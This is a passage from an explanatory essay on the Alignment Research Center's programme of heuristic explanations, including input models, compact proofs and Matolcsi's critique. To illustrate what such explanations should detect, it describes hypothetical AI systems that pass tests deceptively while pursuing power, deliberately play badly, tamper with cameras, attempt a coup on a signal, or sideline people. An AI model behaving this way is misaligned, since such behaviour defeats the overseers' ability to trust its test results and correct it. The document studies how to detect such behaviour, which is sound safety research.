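This is worse than the 1 bit loss of a network that has learned nothing and predicts 50% for each, so the explanation would imply that training had harmed the network. The explanation can give the true loss only if the input model contains the same regularity that the network learned.

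In general, the predicted loss is the input model's uncertainty about the next token plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the input model's probabilities and the network's. The divergence is never negative, so if an explanation correctly derives an average loss of 0.47 bits, its input model can have an average uncertainty of at most 0.47 bits. In effect, the input model has to include a predictor of text about as good as the network itself. Tables of short n-grams would not be enough, because their predictions often differ even from those of small language models.

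Other averages require a less detailed model of the inputs. How often the network's top prediction is b after a depends on how often a occurs, but not on what follows a. An image classifier's loss depends on how the labels relate to the images, so the input model used to explain it doesn't have to predict individual pixels. For such cases, Finzi and colleagues define a conditional version of epiplexity that counts only the structure needed to predict the label from the image.

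However, ARC wants to explain a language model's low loss first and then use that explanation to answer other questions, so it would face the most demanding case from the start.

### Compact proofs

If a researcher chooses a simple input distribution, almost the whole explanation can be about the network. For *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four integers from 0 to 63. All 64⁴ sequences (about 16.8 million) were equally likely, so one sentence describes the input distribution completely.

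Each transformer has a single attention head, a component that takes a weighted average of information from the four positions. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number that is smaller by one, so the largest number usually dominates the average. The head then copies that number to the output.

Gross and colleagues used this understanding to construct computer-assisted proofs that a network's accuracy was at least a certain value. They measured the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations needed to check it.

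| Proof | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every sequence | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Simplify the calculation further | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |

Checking every sequence requires no understanding of the network and gives its exact accuracy. The second proof relies on the fact that these transformers must be right on a sequence if they are right on certain simpler ones, which have the same largest and last numbers and at most one other number. This makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points.

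The shortest proofs avoid even this list of cases by considering parts of the calculation separately. Some also replace the matrix that determines attention with an approximation that keeps only the size of each number. A proof has to allow for the worst combination of the resulting errors. The guarantee fell from 70.2% to 34.9% without a trick for combining the errors more carefully, and some other short proofs guaranteed almost nothing. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be better for networks that the approximation fitted more closely.

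Small errors were the main obstacle. When Gross and colleagues approximated each of the attention matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the proof useless. They suspect there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up across a network. ARC, which funded the work, concludes that proofs are too strict for large networks. Its heuristic explanation of the same transformer roughly follows the second proof but estimates the errors instead of assuming the worst, and the result was much closer to the true accuracy.

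*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) later used compact proofs to compare rival explanations of networks that learn to combine two elements of a mathematical group, as in adding hours on a clock face. According to one explanation, certain units give the same output for every element in a block, so checking one element from each block is enough. The resulting guarantees were worthless. Another explanation, which describes more of the circuit, gave useful guarantees for most of the trained networks. For one example network, the guarantee was 0% with the first explanation and 100% with the second.

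*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a review of how to judge explanations of networks, praises compact proofs for rewarding accuracy and simplicity together. But the method takes the data distribution as given. In both studies, the guarantee is stated as a proportion of all possible inputs, so the inputs need almost no description. Gross and colleagues say that their method extends easily to other distributions and, with a little work, to a loss like the one used for text. Although the mathematics may extend this way, somebody would still have to write down the distribution of text, which could be the longest part of the proof for a language model.

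### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture, the *matching sampling principle*, includes a limit on the length of an explanation. It holds that every type of network has an estimator, an algorithm that estimates the network's average output from its parameters θ and an explanation π. For every θ, there should be a π that makes the estimator accurate and is no longer than some fixed multiple of |θ|, the total size of the parameters.

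The required accuracy depends on the time available. If the estimator has about as much time as it takes to run the network on 1/ε² random inputs, its mean squared error must be no larger than that of sampling, which is ε² times the variance of the output. The estimator must also be mechanistic.

In this simple form, the principle is trivial, because π could contain the answer. The Alignment Research Center therefore gives the network another input, c, called the context. The estimator has to predict the average output for a given c, and its predictions have to be accurate on average over random choices of c. If c has 100 bits, there are 2¹⁰⁰ averages to predict, far too many to list in π.

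The same idea helps with the 20 pixels. We could state the firing rate of one unit with a single number, which is much shorter than describing the light. But there are about a million such units, one for each subset of the pixels, and the 41 numbers in the model with one light predict all their rates.

Some facts about a network have no explanation, so the estimator has to compute them, which adds computing time but doesn't make the explanation longer. Suppose a circuit reads 100 random bits but only the first ten affect its output, and by chance it outputs 1 for 49% of the 1,024 combinations of those ten. The explanation should include the fact that only ten bits matter, but not the 49% figure, which the estimator can find by checking the 1,024 cases.

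ARC gives a practical and a philosophical reason for the limit of order |θ|. It wants to learn π while the network trains, so updating π should take about as long as updating θ. ARC also argues that it would be an "outrageous coincidence" for an object to have much more independent structure than its size. Neither reason proves the limit, and the fixed multiple of |θ| could be large.

The formal statement uses uniformly random bits as inputs. This keeps unexplained facts about the world out of the conjecture, so that it concerns only computation. A generator can still supply structured inputs, but its weights then become part of θ, which raises the limit on the explanation's length. If a classifier with 25 million weights receives images from a generator with 100 million, the limit applies to an explanation of all 125 million.

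In the results so far, the input model has taken up little of the explanation. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* studies random networks with standard Gaussian inputs. The weights serve as the context, so π can be empty. In 2025, ARC was also working on networks with Gaussian inputs and one hidden layer, where the second set of weights had been trained. There, π would list the coefficients of a polynomial that approximates the network. The coefficients fit within the limit as long as the hidden layer has more units than the number of samples to be matched.

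A short explanation is useless if nobody can find it, so another version of the principle also limits the time allowed for finding π. *Returning to ARC* gives less than a 50% chance that explaining what a network does is not much harder than training it.

### Could the input model be smaller than the network?

ARC hopes that, very roughly, only some of the network's parameters correspond to facts that an explanation has to take from the data. The rest would implement things like planning, memory and inference, and we could deduce how these behave once we had the facts.

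Chang and Bergen's bigram subnetworks show that a tiny part of a language model can hold many simple facts about text.

Finzi and colleagues give another reason for optimism, which is that predicting data can require a longer program than producing it. A mystery writer can choose the murderer first and then write the clues, but a reader has to work backwards from the clues. They tested this with random sequences of eight symbols, in which a table gave the probability of each symbol following another. A transformer received part of the table and had to work out the rest from the sequence. It learned more structure than when it received the whole table, although the program that produced the sequences never had to infer anything. If an input model only has to describe how text arises, it may not need all the machinery that a network uses to interpret that text.

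But the argument about loss suggests the opposite. The input model's probabilities must be about as sharp as the network's predictions, and the most compact good predictors of text we have are themselves language models. A slower program might be shorter, as with the row of cells, but nobody knows what that program would be for text.

We also don't know whether a network's parameters divide neatly into facts and machinery. The same weights could contribute to both, and ARC can't measure the share that is facts until it can explain trained networks. That share probably also varies between networks. A network that has memorised a list of random telephone numbers contains almost nothing except facts about its data. Its input model would be the list, and the account of the network would just be that it looks up each number. Under surprise accounting, such a lookup table counts as an explanation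 if nothing shorter exists.

An input model as large as the network would still satisfy the matching sampling principle, since twice |θ| is of order |θ|, so the principle doesn't depend on ARC's hope about the subset. But if we may refer to the weights without counting them toward the explanation's length, we could use a far shorter input model, which assumes that the next token always follows the network's own predictions. In the example with tokens a, b and c, this gives the correct loss of 0.47 bits, but only by assuming that the network is right.

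## What stops the input model from assuming what should be explained?

We can turn almost any statement about a network's behaviour into a statement about its inputs. Suppose a network M has behaved well in every test. We could write an input model that gives zero probability to every input on which M would misbehave. The estimated rate of misbehaviour would then be zero whatever the weights are, which matches the tests but doesn't explain M's behaviour.

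The same input model would fit a network that behaves well only because it recognises the tests and passing them helps it achieve some other aim, such as gaining power. Researchers call this *deceptive alignment*, or scheming. A useful explanation would trace the good behaviour to that aim, but if the input model takes the good behaviour as given, there is no reason to look for the aim.

Every input model has to take some facts about the data as given, and it is difficult to decide what counts as one of these *empirical regularities*. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, thinks this problem is where ARC's plan is most likely to fail. He made this argument in a 2025 series of posts, which ARC considers useful for understanding the objections to its research.

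### Facts with no explanation inside the network

Matolcsi's argument starts with an exception to ARC's hope that everything a network does would have an explanation. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because a man of that name won the US presidency in 2008. He won for economic and political reasons, which had earlier causes, and so on back to the Big Bang. We can't expect to find this history in GPT-2's weights, so the explanation has to assume that "Obama" usually follows "Barack".

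If an explanation can take one fact as given, we need a reason why it can't take others as given too. For example, "M behaves well when a prompt asks it to" is also a pattern that appears reliably in data from tests. Matolcsi knew of no rule that would accept the fact about Obama and reject this one.

In 2025, ARC planned to use a loss function rather than a sharp line between what the input model could assume and what had to be explained. The loss function would score explanations by how much they explained and how important those things were. A search algorithm would build an explanation piece by piece, using a fixed percentage of the compute spent on training. It would treat simple regularities like axioms, and explaining them would not improve its score. For the search to improve its score by finding a hidden aim, good behaviour in tests would have to be easy to break down into simpler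 claims. Matolcsi doubted that such a loss function was possible.

### Apples and the Moon

The search also has to allocate its limited compute well, a problem Matolcsi calls *capacity allocation*. Suppose a network has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, and uses both facts, but has no theory connecting them. By most standards, an explanation that derived both from gravity would be better than one that listed them separately. But if the score rewards such connections, the search may use all its compute rediscovering Newton's theory, which the network never learned. Finding explanations that the network lacks could take far more compute than training did, and the search might never reach the facts that matter for deception.

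But if the score doesn't reward such connections, it may not reward connecting good behaviour in tests to a hidden aim either.

Explaining only the network's own reasoning and ignoring the outside world would not be enough. Matolcsi doubts that anyone could separate the two. Some facts about the world also matter for safety. For example, if a network would attempt a coup on seeing a particular signal, we would want to explain what it has learned about how likely that signal is. A network's reasoning may also contain many puzzles of its own, as human psychology does, and the search could waste its compute on those instead.

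ARC also considered working backwards from catastrophes by attaching a catastrophe detector to the network and explaining why the detector rarely responds. This should direct the search to the parts of the network that matter. The detector could be a weaker but trusted model given a long time to think about each action. Matolcsi agreed that this might make capacity allocation easier, but said that ARC had no method for tracing the detector's response back to the relevant parts.

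### Tools, web pages and other people

A network's success may also depend on a Python interpreter, on web pages or on the people it talks to, and we can't learn everything about these from its weights. In 2025, ARC answered that the explanation needs only as much information about these things as the network has learned. Matolcsi objected that this seems to change the question. We want to know why the network succeeds, but an explanation limited to what the network has learned might only show why success is likely according to that information.

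In *Low Probability Estimation* (2025), Matolcsi gives an example in which the missing fact is a correlation. Suppose a network misbehaves when a message is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. The estimated rate of misbehaviour depends enormously on whether these properties tend to occur together, as with the three conditions for a catastrophe described earlier. Any such correlation is a fact about the messages, and the weights may contain no information about it.

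By ARC's standard, the explanation needs to include the correlation only if the network has learned it. Matolcsi considers this reasonable, but points out that most networks have probably learned nothing about how often an odd message will make them misbehave. An estimate could therefore meet the standard and still be badly wrong about the real rate.

It is also unclear what it means for a network to "know" something. A scheming network may explicitly estimate the chance of seeing its signal, and extracting that estimate would be very useful. But the estimate would be part of the network's reasoning on one particular occasion, and Matolcsi doesn't see how carrying distributions through the layers would help find it.

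Alternatively, "know" could refer to whatever training has built into the weights. After more than a year at ARC, Matolcsi still couldn't explain what this would mean in specific cases. One case was estimating how often ChatGPT, given ten random English words, would write at least 100 words ending in "I want to kill you". We know the input distribution exactly here, but if ChatGPT can search the web while it writes, the frequency also depends on facts about web pages.

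Other people and AI systems raise a further problem, because we usually explain their behaviour by their goals. We expect to find food in a shop, even if we don't know where it comes from, because the staff's job is to stack the shelves and they are fairly competent. But suppose an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and we explain why the cameras keep showing the diamond by saying that this is the AI's goal and it is competent. That explanation works equally well whether the AI protects the diamond or tampers with the cameras. Matolcsi could not tell how much such reasoning ARC would allow.

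### Taking the same facts as given as training does

One reply to Matolcsi was that gradient descent already solves a similar problem. A language model doesn't have enough parameters to store every fact separately, so training leads it to learn something general about falling fruit instead of one fact about apples and another about pears. But it has to memorise that "Obama" follows "Barack", because nothing more general predicts it. Reducing the loss is enough to determine which facts the model memorises, without anyone specifying them. A loss function for explanations might work in the same way, so that explanations assume the facts the model memorised.

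On this view, deceptive behaviour would never count as a brute fact. If a network deceives intentionally, its reasons are represented in its weights, so an explanation that followed the training process closely enough would include those reasons.

Matolcsi was not persuaded. It isn't very surprising that training produces a good model of the world, since it combines a preference for simple solutions with a large amount of evidence. But that preference doesn't necessarily rule out scheming. The explanation has to account for scheming reliably, even though this doesn't help with the network's performance or make anything simpler, and it has to do so without also covering everything else that is irrelevant to performance.

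The reply does show that a learning process can determine, without an explicit rule, which facts a network memorises. But an honest network and a scheming one might give the same answer to every training input. A score based only on those answers would then be the same for both, so the explanation also has to depend on how the weights produce the answers.

### ARC's answer in 2026

In 2026, ARC said it intends to explain everything in a purely computational system, and to take facts as given only if they concern data from an unknown input distribution. It had previously expected to take some facts about computation as given, such as the rule that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. This was worrying because if the value of a queen could be accepted without explanation, so could a network's honesty.

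In chess, we know the rules exactly, and we can have each player's complete program. Suppose losing its queen makes a network 96.2% less likely to beat a particular opponent. ARC's explanation should predict this figure from the rules and the programs, more accurately than we could by playing many games. In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, ARC says that a chess network avoids some of the problems of an unknown input distribution, but that its mechanism will probably be just as hard to explain as a language model's.

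The same discussion includes the example of a chess network that sometimes decides not to play well. The explanation would never include a statement that the network isn't trying. But trying is part of how the network wins, so the estimated chance of winning should fall in games where it doesn't try. Similarly, the estimated chance that an investigation would find something badly wrong should jump when the network starts trying to take over. If the input model assumed that the network plays to win or behaves well, neither estimate would change.

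ARC also thinks that it no longer has to choose which behaviours to explain. It plans to learn a single explanation that covers all the structure the network acquires in training, and to leave unstructured details to the estimator. The only choice left is which facts about the data to include, and ARC intends to settle that by learning whatever helps to predict the network's loss.

Under this rule, the input model can list falling apples and the orbiting Moon separately, because both are facts about the data. It could instead include the law of gravity if that were a shorter way of storing them, but it doesn't have to.

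The rule also helps with tools such as calculators. Whether we can assume a calculator is accurate seems to depend on what we have access to. If we have the calculator's code, its accuracy is a computational fact that we need to derive, but if it is an online service, we can only measure its accuracy. The same applies to Matolcsi's example of the Python interpreter, which ARC treats as a well-defined computational environment.

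### How complicated is "M always behaves well"?

The input model that gives zero probability to misbehaviour still seems to satisfy this rule, because it is formally a claim about the inputs. ARC would exclude it by preferring simple facts. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, and a tiny set of parameters in the network represents it. An input distribution on which M always behaves well would have to do something like draw random inputs until it finds one on which M behaves well. Describing this process requires describing M, so the distribution is about as complicated as M. ARC says no Bayesian or machine-learning system would adopt such a hypothesis.

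The samples alone may not rule out the redrawing hypothesis. Suppose M misbehaves on one input in 1,000, and we have 500 samples. There is about a 61% chance that M behaves well on all of them. If it does, the redrawing hypothesis fits the samples slightly better than the true distribution, because it gives no probability to the inputs on which M misbehaves, and none of those appeared. The improvement is about 0.7 bits. If M takes a million bits to describe, this is far too little to justify adding M to the input model.

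However, this works only if the input model can't refer to M without adding to its own length. If it can, the instruction "draw again if M misbehaves" takes only a few words, and so does specifying that the next token follows the network's own predictions. ARC would need to keep the input model separate from the network or count every reference to the weights toward the input model's length.

The result also depends on whether the preference for simplicity applies to the facts or to the explanation as a whole. As an invented example, suppose M takes 100 million bits to describe. A genuine explanation has an input model of 30 million bits and a 90-million-bit account of how the weights produce good behaviour, for a total of 120 million. The empty explanation puts a copy of M in the input model and needs almost nothing else, so its total is about 100 million. The empty explanation therefore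 scores better under surprise accounting, but the genuine one has the simpler input model, at 30 million bits against 100 million. The matching sampling principle does allow the account of the weights to be longer than the weights themselves. ARC says it wants the facts to be as simple as possible, which suggests a separate penalty on the input model.

A complicated fact isn't always a sign of cheating, though. Suppose someone picks a random function f that assigns 0 or 1 to each ten-bit string, then generates pairs of x and f(x). The shortest description of f is usually a table of all 1,024 values. ARC then accepts the table as a brute fact, like the list of random telephone numbers in the earlier example.

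Data can look random without being random. For example, an encryption program with a secret key could produce a table of pairs that nobody without the key could distinguish from a random one. Whether the table counts as an empirical regularity depends on what we know about its source. It does if we have only the pairs, and the input model can then list them, but if we also have the program and the key, the table is a computational fact.

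ARC expects networks that could be misaligned to be quite unlike lookup tables, because much of their behaviour would come from machinery instead of stored facts. Until someone can check this, a large input model could mean either that the world is complicated or that the input model has absorbed some of the network's machinery.

### Patterns in both the data and the network

Some regularities are present in the data and also computed by the network. For example, ARC describes a network that predicts camera footage of a diamond in a vault. In real footage, the diamond looks the same from one frame to the next because objects persist, and the network predicts this pattern too.

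We could say that the network makes these predictions because it was trained to match reality, and in reality diamonds persist. ARC calls this a *teleological* explanation. A mechanistic explanation would leave out the training and show how the weights produce the predictions from the inputs. One network might represent objects as basic units that don't change, while another might simulate atoms and light, which would make persistence a complicated consequence of the simulation.

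The 2026 rule can handle this case. It lets us use the fact that real diamonds persist to explain why the network's predictions come true, because that is a fact about the data. But the network receives only the earlier frames, so we have to derive its prediction from those frames and the weights.

If we skip this derivation, we may miss signs of tampering. Suppose a thief replaces the diamond between two frames with a fake that looks identical on camera. Normally, the picture stays the same because light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms. That explanation no longer applies, so we could in principle notice that the diamond appears on camera for an unusual reason. But if our explanation assumed that the picture stays the same, it would still hold after the theft.

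### Data written by agents and other models

Separating the data from the network is harder when the network generates some of its own inputs. In a long conversation, a chatbot receives its own earlier replies along with the user's messages. An input model learned from transcripts might include the fact that the assistant's earlier replies were honest. This looks like an ordinary fact about text and seems much simpler than a full description of M.

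But it is a fact about M, learned from samples. Suppose the weights make M stay consistent with what it has already said. The explanation could then derive the honesty of each reply from the honesty of earlier ones, without ever explaining why M was honest in the first place. A preference for simple facts would not prevent this.

We could avoid the problem by following ARC's rule and leaving M's replies out of the input model, since they are the result of a computation. We would take only the users' behaviour as given and derive each of M's replies in turn. The input model would then have to describe how users respond to whatever M writes, including text M has never written before.

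Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point out the same kind of loop in reinforcement learning, where a network learns from the results of its own actions and so shapes the data it is trained on. They think any theory of how data affect networks will have to account for this, especially as reinforcement learning becomes a larger part of training.

Text written by other AI systems is also a problem. The Alignment Research Center thinks it is safe to learn about the inputs from samples because nature, unlike the network, has not been optimised to look good to us. But another AI system may have been, so its honest answers in every sample would be no better evidence than M's own record in tests.

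If we have the other system's weights, we can treat the two networks as one computation and explain both. ARC says that predicting the winner of a game between two chess AIs would require this. If the other system is available only as an online service, we have only samples of its behaviour. For much of the text on the web, we don't know whether a person or an AI wrote it.

Matolcsi raised a similar concern about an AI that designs another AI to do its work. ARC agrees that we would be uncertain whether the new AI is aligned, and says the first AI would be uncertain too. ARC hopes to develop methods that an aligned AI could use to build other aligned AIs, but doesn't promise that the AI will succeed.

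### Can ARC leave the problem until later?

In the 2025 discussion of Matolcsi's argument, a member of ARC suggested that a formal theory of heuristic explanations would be useful even if ARC's larger plan failed. Matolcsi replied that such a theory would have to deal with empirical regularities to apply to arbitrary networks. Any single method that could explain a wide range of small networks trained on simple algorithmic tasks would probably have the same limitation.

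After discussing this with others, the member of ARC agreed that no realistic application to alignment can avoid the problem, because any realistic model that might be misaligned will have learned from real data. The only possible exception they found was estimating the probability of a formally defined catastrophe on a formally defined input distribution.

They didn't find this exception very convincing. The network would still have learned from real data, so the explanation would have to cover only what was relevant to the catastrophe, not everything relevant to the network's loss. It was also unclear whether even a formally defined catastrophe could be explained without empirical regularities. Such an estimate would also be less useful, because it would apply only to formal distributions and events.

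The member of ARC still thought it would be easier to develop heuristic explanations first, because questions about real data would then be more concrete, but agreed that some work on both at once was worthwhile. ARC's 2026 plan keeps roughly this order. An advantage of this order is that ARC can't blame empirical regularities if it fails to explain a purely computational system. So far it has not succeeded even with the simplest networks. In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, ARC says that explaining AlgZoo, a collection of small networks trained on algorithmic tasks, would be a huge milestone.

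ARC thinks it could test its approach to real data fairly quickly once it can explain networks in computational settings. Matolcsi, who had stopped following the work closely, thanked ARC for the update but did not assess the new answer.

### From patterns in the data to structure in the network

ARC wants to take facts about the data as given and derive the behaviour of a particular network from its weights. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues think we most need to understand the relation between the data and the weights. They want a theory of how patterns in the data produce structure in the network, and how that structure determines what the network does with new inputs.

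One argument is that good training data are not enough to explain good behaviour. Many settings of the weights can have the same low loss on the training data but behave differently on other inputs. Even if the behaviour we want has the lowest loss, training may still produce different behaviour.

Their argument uses *singular learning theory*, a mathematical theory of Bayesian learning in models such as neural networks. Let u be a simple solution and v a more complicated one with a lower loss. After n training examples, the odds in favour of u are roughly given by

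log(odds) ≈ n(ℓ_v − ℓ_u) + (λ_v − λ_u) log n,

where ℓ is a solution's average loss and λ measures its complexity. The first term favours v, and the second favours u. Since n grows faster than log n, v wins eventually, but this may take a long time.

For example, if the losses differ by 0.001 and the complexities by 10, the simple solution is more probable until there are about 117,000 examples. With 100,000 examples, the odds in its favour are still over three million to one. If v is the behaviour the developers wanted and u is a shortcut that works on most of the training data, Bayesian learning would choose the shortcut.

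Real networks learn by gradient descent, so the formula may not apply to them directly. But Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe an experiment in which small transformers first approached a simpler solution and later moved to a more complicated one, as the theory suggests.

This supports ARC's view that we have to derive good behaviour from the weights instead of inferring it from the training data. It is a bigger problem for the suggestion that an explanation should take as given the same facts that training does. To apply that suggestion, we would need to know how training determines what the network memorises and what it derives, which is part of what Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues want to find out.

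They also warn that some simple and accurate facts about the world could lead to dangerous behaviour. More resources and influence help with almost any goal, and a network may learn this pattern from its data. A superhuman AI might also learn that people make worse decisions than it does, and start to sideline them without openly disobeying. An input model could reasonably assume such facts, but the explanation would still have to show what the network does with them.

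Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues admit that it may be impossible to understand networks well enough to make them safe. They compare the problem to studying the inside of a star, which once seemed inaccessible.
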